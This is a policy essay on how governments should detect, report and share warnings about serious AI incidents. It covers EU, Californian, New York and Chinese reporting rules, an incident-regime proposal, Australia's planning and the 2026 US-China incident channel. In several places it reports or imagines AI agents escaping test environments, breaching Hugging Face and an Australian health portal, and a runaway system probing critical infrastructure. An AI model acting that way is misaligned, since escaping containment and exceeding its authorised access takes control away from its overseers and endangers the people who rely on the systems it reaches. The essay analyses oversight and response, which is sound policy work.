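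Anthropic's warning and the laboratory trial are consistent because they addressed different users and models. The trial measured what beginners working alone could finish in eight weeks with models from mid-2025, while Anthropic was judging how much a newer model could help people with money and expertise. The trial had a control group, but Anthropic was assessing its own product, and outsiders cannot easily check its judgement. Together, they suggest that emergency planners should worry less about a lone amateur than about a small group with some training. Neither the trial nor the written tests measured help with chemical or nuclear weapons, for which obtaining the materials may be the harder part.

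### What an earlier alarm would need

A developer that finds a worrying conversation needs to know whom to tell. The recipient would have to answer at any hour, understand enough biology or chemistry to judge the danger, and be able to send police to the suspect, who may be in another country. Health ministries usually can't send police, and police forces don't usually employ biologists. WHO's network of national contact points is a good model for reaching someone quickly. WHO itself would be the wrong recipient, because it has to pass on whatever information states need to respond to a health risk, and a warning about a suspect should reach far fewer people than that.

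The report could also be dangerous, because if the model gave the man useful instructions, anyone who reads the full conversation gets them too. The developer could first send only his location, the general type of weapon and how far he seems to have got, and share the full conversation only with a few cleared specialists. This would also protect the privacy of people who turn out to be innocent.

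Most flagged users will be innocent, since students, doctors and novelists also ask about deadly diseases. Suppose that ten of a developer's 100 million users are planning an attack, and that its software catches nine of them while wrongly flagging only one innocent user in 10,000. The police would receive about 10,000 false alarms along with the nine real ones. An alarm system therefore needs rules on what further evidence, such as an order for suspicious equipment, is needed before anyone passes a case on, and on what a government may do before it has checked the case. Developers may also hold back reports if they fear blame. Zhang and colleagues note that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI addresses this by not treating a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

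None of this helps with open-weight models, whose developers have no logs of what people do on their own computers. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that the Code of Practice acknowledges this difficulty and calls for developers to focus on safeguards before release. They cite a 2024 estimate that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months. If the gap is still about that size, a closed model's logs would give useful warning of a new ability for about that long before people could get the same help unobserved.

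One alternative is to warn about the model before anyone misuses it. Zhang and colleagues recommend that China require developers to set danger thresholds in advance, test their models against them and tighten security when a model crosses one. The Code of Practice similarly asks developers to estimate when they will pass their highest risk level, so that authorities can prepare. This approach avoids the privacy problems and mass false alarms, and it works for open-weight models if the developer tests them before release, but it cannot identify the man in country A.

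The other option is to watch for the physical steps someone must take to build a weapon after consulting a model. In the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026), a bipartisan American commission calls for better screening of synthetic DNA orders, along with disease surveillance and forensic tools for tracing an attack. The United States has also issued new rules on such orders, according to Homeland Security Newswire. A supplier can notice a suspicious order whichever model the customer used, and an order is stronger evidence of intent than a question. But a supplier whose customer is in another country will, too, need to know which foreign authority to call.

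## The case for national reporting duties and emergency plans first

A government cannot warn its neighbours about an AI incident that nobody has reported to it, and a company may have commercial reasons to keep quiet. In 2026, OpenAI and other developers often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. People who favour the national approach argue that each country should first require developers to report incidents and prepare a plan for acting on the reports. Without those, governments would have little to share under a treaty or over a hotline.

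The main alternative to a legal duty is a voluntary promise, and companies have a mixed record of keeping those. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, but Zhang and colleagues report that eight have not done so. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems, which roughly means that one company achieves little by stopping alone. Only states can pass a law that binds every competitor, and such a law removes much of that difficulty.

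States also hold most of the legal powers a response needs, such as the power to order a company to open its records. An international body would have to ask a government to use those powers.

### What the current laws require

The EU has two sets of reporting rules. Article 73 of its AI Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, which include safety components of regulated products and systems used in areas such as employment and law enforcement. The Code of Practice covers general-purpose models capable enough to pose a "systemic risk". Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in another way that it meets the Act's binding obligations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to large developers of the most advanced models.

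The terms of Article 73 in the table come from the official text in the European Commission's *Article 73*, and the deadlines for the other three come from Zhang and colleagues.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Duty to tell other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk system leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" | The authority in the EU country where the incident occurred or, for some systems, the EU's AI Office | National authorities must notify the European Commission immediately. No duty to tell countries outside the EU |
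| EU Code of Practice | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; other deadlines for other harms | AI Office | None |
| California, SB 53 | An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | State government | None |
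| New York, RAISE Act | A safety incident | 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 | State government | None |

Article 73 is less strict in practice than it looks in the table. It formally took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, an annotated copy of the law. But a few days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, had postponed the rules that define which systems count as high-risk, without changing Article 73's own date. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The duty therefore probably applies to almost nothing until December 2027.

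The EU AI Act's high-risk requirements will cover a system already on the market only if somebody substantially modifies it after the new date, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary. A private company that installs an AI system in mid-2027 and leaves it unchanged might therefore never have to comply, although public authorities must do so by August 2030.

Infrastructure operators may rarely use Article 73. The law firm Latham & Watkins explains that, under the Commission's draft guidance, operators in sectors covered by the NIS2 cybersecurity directive would use it only to report violations of fundamental rights. They would report everything else under their existing rules. If an AI system failed at a power company, the report would go through the cybersecurity reporting chain, which gives the developer no role.

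One trigger in Article 73, a "widespread infringement", does depend on borders. A copy of the European Commission's draft guidance, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), defines it as a breach of EU law that has harmed, or is likely to harm, people in at least two EU countries other than the one where it originated. Only EU countries count, so harm in Morocco or Ukraine would not meet the definition.

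The Omnibus also changed who receives some of the reports. When one company builds both a general-purpose model and the system based on it, that company will usually report to the AI Office, which must then inform the authority in the country where the company or its legal representative is based. If an American developer had its representative in Ireland and the victims were in Poland, the AI Office would have to inform the Irish authority. The new provision doesn't mention the country where the harm occurred.

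In the earlier example of a power distributor in country A and hospitals in country B, suppose that the developer is Californian, has signed the EU Code, and learns at hour 20 that criminals are using its model in the attack. If all the deadlines run from that moment, it has to tell California by hour 44, the AI Office by hour 68 and, from 2027, New York by hour 92. The EU deadline applies only if the disruption is "irreversible", so the developer could argue that it has longer if engineers have already restored the power.

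These reports would give two governments information that neither has today, perhaps including a list of other targets. But California would have no duty to tell A or B. The AI Office, which is part of the same union as the victims, could call their CERTs on its own initiative, but the Code doesn't require it to.

### The United States beyond California and New York

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and The Future Society finds no federal plan for a system that crosses a dangerous capability threshold. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for better incident response and a centre led by the Department of Homeland Security where companies would share information about threats to AI, according to SC Media's *Trump's AI Action Plan pairs security push with regulatory rollback*.

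On 12 November 2026, Emil Michael, vice chair of the president's AI task force and the Defense Department's technology lead, described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. Task force members also discussed how to let infrastructure operators disclose attacks and weaknesses "without fear of legal consequences", as CNA puts it. Patients may sue a hospital that admits to a breach, so legal protection could bring in reports that a reporting duty alone would not.

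The meeting produced no announced decision or timetable, according to Infobae's *El grupo de asesores de IA de Trump busca que bancos* (2026), which is based on Reuters reporting. The government did not specify whether reporting would be compulsory or which sectors it would cover. A voluntary standard would give up the main advantage of acting nationally, the state's power to compel companies. Infobae also cites a comment from the technology site The Next Web that the industry is unlikely to volunteer bad news.

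The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was also due to expire in December 2026. It protects companies that monitor their networks for threats and share what they find, which might otherwise break wiretapping rules. If Congress didn't renew it, American companies would have a new reason to hold back information while the president's advisers were looking for ways to make them share more.

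### China's four phases

China has gone furthest in treating AI as a subject for emergency planning. In April 2025, President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, that the country needed systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. Officials could build on an arrangement they already used for natural disasters, serious accidents and epidemics. Zhang and colleagues describe its four phases, which the Emergency Response Law sets out:

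- Prevention and preparedness: reduce the chance of an emergency and agree in advance who will do what.
- Monitoring and early warning: detect a developing emergency as soon as possible.
- Response and rescue: contain it and limit the harm.
- Recovery and reconstruction: repair the damage and improve the plan.

In September 2025, a national standards committee, TC260, issued a guide that applies these phases to generative AI services, such as chatbots and image generators. The guide sorts security incidents into four levels of severity and ten categories, which include cyberattacks generated with AI and tampering with a model. It recommends that companies monitor their models' inputs and outputs automatically and in real time. It also recommends that they act quickly when an incident occurs and then assess their own response.

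A company that uses the guide can settle questions of severity before an incident, and its staff can follow the same steps that local officials use for a flood. A law that only sets a deadline lacks these advantages. But the guide is a recommendation, and Zhang and colleagues find that China's AI rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. They consider preparation for catastrophes underdeveloped. Outsiders also have difficulty telling how well companies prepare, since only three of 13 Chinese developers in one survey had published results of their risk tests.

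In early 2026, technology companies and local governments in China rapidly adopted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. The country's national CERT warned that the agent could misunderstand its instructions and delete emails or important business data. Central regulators quickly restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies. They did not need the developer's help because they had authority over the users. Most governments can give similar orders to their own agencies, though few control as much of the economy.

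The OpenClaw case was mild and the regulators acted inside China, so it doesn't show whether Beijing would warn other countries. Zhang and colleagues' account of the four phases includes no step for warning them.

### Reporting before anyone is hurt

A report under Article 73 comes after the harm, because an incident counts as serious only if the system has led to harm. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes an American law that would start earlier and have three phases.

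In the first, the developer writes a "national security case" before it releases a model. This is a structured argument, supported by test results, that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk. For example, the developer might claim that the model cannot usefully help a non-expert attack critical infrastructure. Any event that weakens a claim in the case counts as an incident. If the developer discovers that the model is helping somebody attack an electricity substation, it must report this even if the attack fails.

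In the second phase, the developer notifies a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident. Both sides have named contacts, and the agency could run a telephone line staffed around the clock. The agency coordinates any necessary containment, for instance by bringing together grid companies and other parts of government.

The third phase starts once the immediate threat is over. The agency can investigate the cause, with access to the model and the developer's documents, and can then order every relevant developer to fix the same weakness.

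Ortega defends this definition mainly on practical grounds. The OECD's category of a serious hazard includes events that "could plausibly lead to" severe harm. An employee on a night shift may not know whether misuse of a model against a water treatment plant meets that test, especially if no water engineer is available. With a national security case, experts do much of the thinking months earlier, and the employee only has to check whether a written claim still holds.

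He models the regime on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms, where the worst accidents could also kill thousands. Nuclear operators must report incidents within one to 24 hours, depending on severity. In 2024, one operator reported that a secondary containment facility had been out of action for eight hours, even though nothing suggested the reactor would melt down. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the nuclear regulator stationed at least two inspectors at every plant.

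The comparison supports a duty to report near misses better than it supports the idea that developers will recognise them. A nuclear operator knows what each safety system is for and can see when it stops working, whereas an AI developer is trying to list in advance what a model might help strangers do. Ortega acknowledges that developers would have an incentive to make as few claims as possible, so he suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on some broad claims. He also acknowledges that he leaves open how strong the evidence must be before it "weakens" a claim, how hard developers must look for incidents, and how the regime would treat open-weight models.

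The regime would also miss some incidents that happen before release, because it covers only publicly deployed models. The OpenAI agent that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, for example, had broken out of a test environment. Ortega notes that developers could write cases for internal use too, and the events of 2026 make that extension look necessary.

Somani and colleagues are more cautious about reporting duties in their July 2025 RAND report on loss of control, meaning that people can no longer adequately constrain an autonomous AI system. They found that governments had no common framework for recognising such an incident and no clear thresholds for starting an emergency response. Detection relied mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little outside checking. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments agree on a definition and on criteria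 for detection, and "consider" mandatory reporting. If a government passed a 24-hour reporting rule before that agreement, it might receive very few reports of loss of control, because each developer could apply its own definition.

The other recommendations would give the government more than one source of information. They include secure ways for employees of AI companies to disclose problems, legal protection for those who do, and better tracking of the computing power that AI systems use. An employee could then raise the alarm if managers decided that an event did not need reporting. Developers would also write down when a problem must go to senior staff or to the government, and practise the procedure regularly.

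### A plan for a country without a leading developer

Reporting laws are most useful in countries where AI developers are based, so Australia is a better example for other countries. Its National AI Plan, released in December 2025, leaves AI incidents to the existing crisis framework, which assigns a minister and a set of procedures to each type of hazard. Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors, an Australian charity, argue in Open Forum that AI should become a separate hazard category with its own plan.

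They object that officials would otherwise treat an AI emergency as a cyber incident, which Australia defines by its effect on the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. If somebody uses a model to learn how to make a biological weapon, no computer has been breached. The cybersecurity minister would still be in charge, without the police and biologists the response needs.

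Under the proposal, the government's crisis managers would meet AI developers, data centre operators and independent experts before an incident happened. The plan would list possible measures, such as restricting access to a model, reverting to an earlier version or isolating the affected systems, and specify who can authorise each one. It would also record what else would stop working if officials switched a system off. The proposal calls for the government to practise all this in its national exercises and to review whether its infrastructure law should cover companies that supply computing power for AI.

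Most of these measures are cheap, and useful whatever other countries do. A hospital that has rehearsed working on paper will cope better with a failed AI system, wherever the developer is. But several require somebody abroad to act. An Australian minister can approve a request to restrict an American model, but the American company or its government has to carry it out. Grundy and Sadler accept this, and ask for practical lines of communication with foreign counterparts, above all in the United States.

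### Whether national duties can be joined up later

Most countries are in Australia's position, and this is the main weakness of putting national duties first. If Kenya copied Article 73 word for word, it would still have to get reports from companies whose offices, staff and records are in other countries.

A country can require incident reports from foreign companies that sell in its market. Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to any company that sells a high-risk system in the EU, wherever it is based. The AI Office can back its demands with daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover. Few countries have a market large enough to make that threat credible, because a developer might leave a small market rather than comply. Even the AI Office can inspect only premises inside the EU. It can also be slow to act. When a national authority asks it to look into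 a company that the Office supervises, the Office has up to four months to announce whether it will use its powers.

The other weakness, shown in the last column of the table, is that a report to California helps Poland only if somebody in California decides to pass it on. Supporters of the national approach reply that governments can align and connect their reporting duties once each has a working system.

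There is some evidence for this. New York passed a law within months of California's, with nearly the same text. Zhang and colleagues find that official documents in China, the EU and the two states identify many of the same dangers, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Legislators can also amend these laws quickly. The EU's Omnibus went from proposal to law in about nine months, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

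However, the EU used those nine months largely to postpone duties. It has also struggled to set up national authorities at the same pace, even though its members share a parliament and a court. Member states had until August 2025 to designate the bodies that supervise AI. A year later, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, only a limited number had notified the Commission of their single point of contact, and the Commission had not published its final guidance on Article 73. California and New York share a language, a federal government and many of the same companies, so their agreement is weak evidence that Washington and Beijing would accept each other's definitions.

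Aligning the laws would require a common definition of a serious incident, a short standard reporting form, a contact in each country who answers at any hour, and a duty on whoever receives a report to warn the governments affected. The duty to warn is the most important of these and the easiest to draft. EU members already have to inform one another of serious cyber incidents that cross their borders. Governments will want exceptions for secret intelligence and unfixed security flaws, but the laws can limit what a warning contains and still require one.

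The United States and China have good reason to start with national duties, because only they can compel the leading developers to report. Each can also require its own officials to pass warnings to other countries without waiting for a treaty. If the American task force's standards omit that requirement, a later Congress will have to revise them, possibly after an emergency in which Washington received a report and didn't share it abroad.

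## The case for a direct channel between the United States and China

Supporters of a direct channel think China's is the most important foreign government for American officials to share incident reports with. Companies in the two countries make the world's most powerful models, so in most serious incidents one of the two governments could probably reach the developer. The two countries are also nuclear-armed rivals, and each might mistake an accident involving the other's AI for an attack. An incident channel, a standing line on which governments warn each other of serious AI incidents, could help them stop a dangerous system sooner and avoid retaliating over an accident.

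The two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up such a channel. By late November they had not said publicly which incidents it would cover or who would answer a warning.

### How an accident could look like an attack

Suppose an American company is testing AI agents, and some of them escape the test environment and disrupt a power company in China. Chinese engineers trace the intruders to American machines, but they cannot tell whether the company lost control of its agents or the US government sent them. American officials would have similar doubts if the agents were Chinese. In November 2024, President Biden raised "deep concerns" with Xi Jinping about Chinese cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). After another intrusion from China, officials in Washington would probably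 suspect the Chinese government first.

Automatic defences could make this worse. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai warns that one country's defensive AI might respond to suspicious activity on its own. The other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. Jiang proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. One government could use it to tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

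In the power company example, Washington could send that message only if the developer had told it about the escape. Beijing would also need a reason to believe the message, because a government that had ordered the attack could also call it an accident. Washington could name other Chinese networks that the agents had reached and say when the developer would shut the agents down. If Chinese engineers found the agents in those networks and saw them stop on time, an accident would look more plausible. It still wouldn't be certain, since a deliberate attacker would know the same things, but Beijing could at least start repairs sooner.

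### What the Cold War agreements offer

Supporters often cite the hotline between Washington and Moscow. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024), Christian Ruhl took two agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union as models. The two countries signed the first, which created the hotline, in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown that ordinary diplomatic messages were too slow. The Soviet embassy in Washington had been sending its telegrams by messenger. Leaders later used the hotline to try to calm several crises, including the Six-Day War of 1967.

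The 1963 agreement created the line but did not specify which events the two governments had to report. The Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971 added such requirements. For example, each side had to warn the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. Some of the 1971 agreement's terms would suit AI better than others.

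| Cold War term | Possible version for AI | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the line working and deliver messages promptly to the head of government (1963) | A contact point that answers at any hour | Well, although technical staff should handle most AI warnings |
| Warn of an accidental or unauthorised nuclear incident (1971) | Warn of an AI system that attacks the other country's infrastructure without authorisation | Partly. Governments controlled the nuclear weapons, but a private company may be the first to know about a runaway agent |
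| Try to make the weapon harmless (1971) | Have the developer shut the system down | Only for closed models |
| Warn of unidentified objects on missile warning systems, or of interference with those systems (1971) | Warn of unexplained AI activity in nuclear command networks | Well for nuclear systems. Ordinary networks face too many intrusions to report them all |
| Announce certain missile launches in advance (1971) | Announce risky tests of AI agents in advance | Poorly. Companies keep their tests secret and do not plan for agents to escape |

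So far, the US-China agreement resembles the one from 1963. The two governments have promised a line but have not published any duty to use it.

Ruhl also argued for starting with a hotline because Washington and Beijing could agree on one without first settling harder disputes, such as American limits on exports of advanced chips. He warned that because AI was advancing quickly, any arrangement had to work for future models as well as current ones. A duty to warn about harmful effects, such as damage to a power network, would stay useful longer than a list of dangerous models.

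### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue when they met in Beijing in May but did not formalise it. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met He Lifeng, China's senior economic official, in New York. According to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Bessent then told reporters that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but did not explain how it would work. The next day, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out chip controls and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted.

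Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and each government published its own account. The White House fact sheet, released late on 25 September, is quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). It announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" (SI is Trump's preferred name for AI) and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The next exchange in the dialogue would take place by November.

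China's statement of 26 September called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and likewise promised an exchange in November and a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). It also said that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, but China kept its own. The difference does no harm while both names refer to the same technology, but a written threshold for warnings would need a common definition.

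A working group of US and Chinese defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication. The Pentagon said the officials recognised the importance of practical mechanisms to reduce risk, but it gave no details of any agreement, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. UA.News called this the group's first meeting, but China's defence ministry counted it as the fourth, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Neither account mentions AI, so the military talks may produce a communication line separate from the one for AI incidents.

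In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent repeated that the two countries had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But he warned against "illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, China promised greater cooperation on AI and an action plan for the whole relationship, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The next day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers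 few results* (2026).

Bessent also said on 20 November that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. No written statement from the talks included this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In late November, TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

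The two governments have agreed to keep talking and to create a channel, but they have not announced a threshold for warnings, a staff, a standard message or a time limit for replying. News reports from Shenzhen do not make clear whether officials held the exchange planned for November under the AI dialogue. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, at the summit of the G20 group of large economies.

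### What a working channel would need

Each government would first have to learn about incidents from its own companies. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told the American broadcaster VOA that both countries would need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. It is unclear whether either country has a system that would suit the channel, since the American reporting duties are state laws and China's guide is only a recommendation. The governments could open the channel before finishing these systems, but they might then learn of an incident from the news and have little to add.

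They would also need to agree on what should trigger a warning. Triolo suggests one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In the power company example, Triolo's trigger would produce a warning when the agents first got into the company's network, while Chan's might not produce one until the power failed. Triolo's would give responders more time, but it could also produce so many warnings about minor intrusions that officials stop reading them carefully.

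The people who receive warnings must also be able to understand them. Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Deciding where to put them may be easier in China, where the foreign ministry's arms control department already handles AI. In the United States, responsibility is spread across the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies, and the Treasury proposed the channel. A Chinese official with an urgent warning should not have to work out which agency to call.

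Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, proposes that the two countries agree on contact points, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures. A first message could be short, perhaps giving the time, the affected networks, whether the AI system is still running and whom to call back. To check whether anyone answers at night, the two sides could rehearse with invented incidents, which would not expose real secrets.

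National leaders should hear directly about only a few of these incidents. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. In either case, she would involve both leaders quickly if the incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. For most other incidents, a call between leaders would probably slow the response, because the people who could be fixing the problem would have to brief them first.

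Sisson and Jiang also want the two countries to agree on what their militaries may do with AI. Both take part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua have run since 2019, and they published their proposals before the September summit. Sisson would allow only humans to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or most important infrastructure. Jiang would ban AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems, and would protect energy, finance and healthcare.

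Such rules would make warnings easier to interpret. If both militaries had promised that a human would authorise every such attack, a government that found an AI agent in its nuclear command network could ask over the hotline whether anyone had authorised it. Jiang also proposes that the two countries define "meaningful human control", since one military might require an officer to approve each attack while the other let an officer approve hundreds at once. Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals. The understanding from Shenzhen has a similar aim, but each side can interpret it as it likes because there is no written text.

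### Whether China would answer

The main objection to a direct channel is that China has repeatedly left American calls unanswered in a crisis. After American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. China suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In February 2023, Chinese officials refused to take American calls about a suspected Chinese spy balloon. The two countries agreed in November 2023 to restore the suspended hotline but have made little use of it.

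Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University attributes the silence partly to how the Chinese state works. Junior officers have little freedom to act, and nobody wants to speak to the Americans until the top leadership decides on a response, which "may take days if not longer". An AI agent could do a lot of damage in that time.

Ruhl knew of this record and took it as a reason to work harder on hotlines, so that the two countries could build the habit of using them. But he also credited the Cuban missile crisis with creating that habit between Washington and Moscow, and an AI channel is meant to work without such a crisis first. Sun argues that an alert system does not require the two countries to trust each other first, only to recognise that both are vulnerable. That may explain why they agreed to a channel, but it may not be enough to make them use it, since China was vulnerable in 1999 too.

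A better reply is that a warning can be useful even if nobody responds to it. If Beijing authorised its duty staff in advance to pass American warnings to the companies at risk, they could do so while the leadership was still deciding what to tell Washington. Passing on a warning would also be easier for them than negotiating by telephone. This arrangement would help much less if the runaway agents were Chinese, because the United States would then depend on Beijing to volunteer the first warning.

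Regular contact seems easier than crisis calls. The two militaries met to review their rules for encounters at sea and in the air in Hawaii in May 2026 and again in Shanghai in November. But relations were fairly good that year, so these meetings don't show that an AI channel would survive a serious dispute, and one may come soon. Washington tightened its chip controls days before the Shenzhen summit, China threatened countermeasures, and their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Since the AI channel grew out of talks led by economic officials, China could suspend it over chips much as it suspended the hotline over Taiwan.

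### Secrecy, companies and other countries

American officials may also hesitate to tell a competitor about failures in the most advanced American systems. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by collecting their output, an accusation China denied. A detailed account of how an agent escaped could help a rival estimate what the model can do, or help an attacker repeat the incident. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, thinks the modest results of September may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

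However, to protect a power company, China would need to know which networks were at risk and how to recognise the agents, not how the model was trained or the model itself. It could probably learn much of that from its own computers anyway. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects could reveal more than an incident warning would. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. They could, for example, agree not to use warnings as evidence in sanctions or trade cases.

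Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore notes that the plan has no role for private companies, although they run the AI systems and would usually have to stop them. Each government could fix this by connecting the channel's staff to the emergency contacts of developers in its own country. Harjani also expects the channel to do little to slow the competition between the two countries. That is fair, but a hotline can prevent a misunderstanding without slowing the competition, as the one between Washington and Moscow was meant to do during the arms race.

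The harder problem is that the channel would exclude most countries. In 2026, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A channel for incidents between the United States and China would not have covered this one, because the developer was American and the victim was Australian. Supporters can reply that two governments will agree faster than 193, and that fewer accidents between the two largest AI powers would make everyone safer. They could also promise to warn any other country in danger, but nothing they have published includes a duty to do so.

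Ruhl himself imagined a case in which a channel between the two powers would not be enough. A leading AI company in a third country has trained a system that starts gathering money on the world's stock markets and trying to get into systems linked to critical infrastructure. China finds out and calls Washington, and the two may have only minutes to act. Neither can order the company to switch the system off, so they would have to reach the government that can, which would not be part of the channel.

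## The case for existing bodies and allied networks instead of a new global authority

Governments can already use channels such as CERT networks, WHO and intelligence-sharing between allies to warn countries that would be left out of a Washington-Beijing channel. One group of proposals would add AI expertise to these arrangements instead of creating a global AI authority.

Supporters of existing bodies and allied networks make two different arguments. The practical one is that trained responders already exist and a parallel system would duplicate their work. The political one comes from the US government, which opposes global rules that could restrain American developers. Someone could accept the practical argument and still want a treaty, and the US government could reject global rules even if existing bodies were incapable of responding well.

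### An AI-enabled cyberattack is still a cyberattack

If attackers use AI to shut down a hospital's computers, technicians still have to isolate the network and restore the patient records. If somebody grows a virus with a chatbot's help, doctors still have to find the cases and trace their contacts. This work takes training and working relationships abroad, which a new authority would need years to build. With a separate AI authority, the hospital also wouldn't know whom to call in the first hours, before it knew whether AI played a part.

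Cyber agencies have mostly given advice that fits this view. On 22 June 2026, the agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform hacking within months. But they described their five recommended measures as urgent rather than new, according to Nairametrics' *Five Eyes alliance warn AI is rapidly accelerating global cyber threats* (2026). The measures include installing security updates faster, replacing unsupported systems and testing response plans. Catriona Robinson, who heads New Zealand's cyber security centre, urged leaders to put foundational practices first, according to IBTimes UK's *Spy Agencies Say AI Cyber Threats Are Only Months Away* (2026). Because the agencies were advising organisations that might be attacked, their statement is good evidence that ordinary defences still matter,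 but it provides little evidence about how governments should coordinate.

In October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the US government, issued ten voluntary practices with CISA and the National Security Agency for developers whose AI agents break the operator's rules during training or testing. The agencies advise developers to watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that they have contained the agent before it resumes work, and notify the government. They based these steps on NIST's general guide to cyber incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. President Trump's AI Action Plan had called for making AI incidents part of existing doctrine in this way.

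A month later, however, NIST published a report on a workshop with more than 400 participants. The report concluded that traditional response procedures "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. Ordinary monitoring may miss a change in a model's behaviour. Isolating one computer may not stop an agent that can use several connected services, and investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident because the same model can act differently the second time, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

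NIST plans to revise its guide rather than replace it. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that one part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The second part matters because an AI system that nobody has hacked can still do harm. The practical argument for existing bodies is therefore most convincing when people use AI as a tool for a familiar kind of attack, and weaker when an agent acts on its own, since responders have less experience with such incidents.

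Chatham House also argues from history that crises tend to activate existing mechanisms. For example, American officials had drafted an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, years before governments adopted it in Kigali in 2016. But this example supports drafting early more than it supports avoiding new treaties. The two nuclear conventions of 1986 also only partly support the argument. They gave much of the work to the IAEA, which already existed, but they also created new duties.

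### Why the US government opposes global rules

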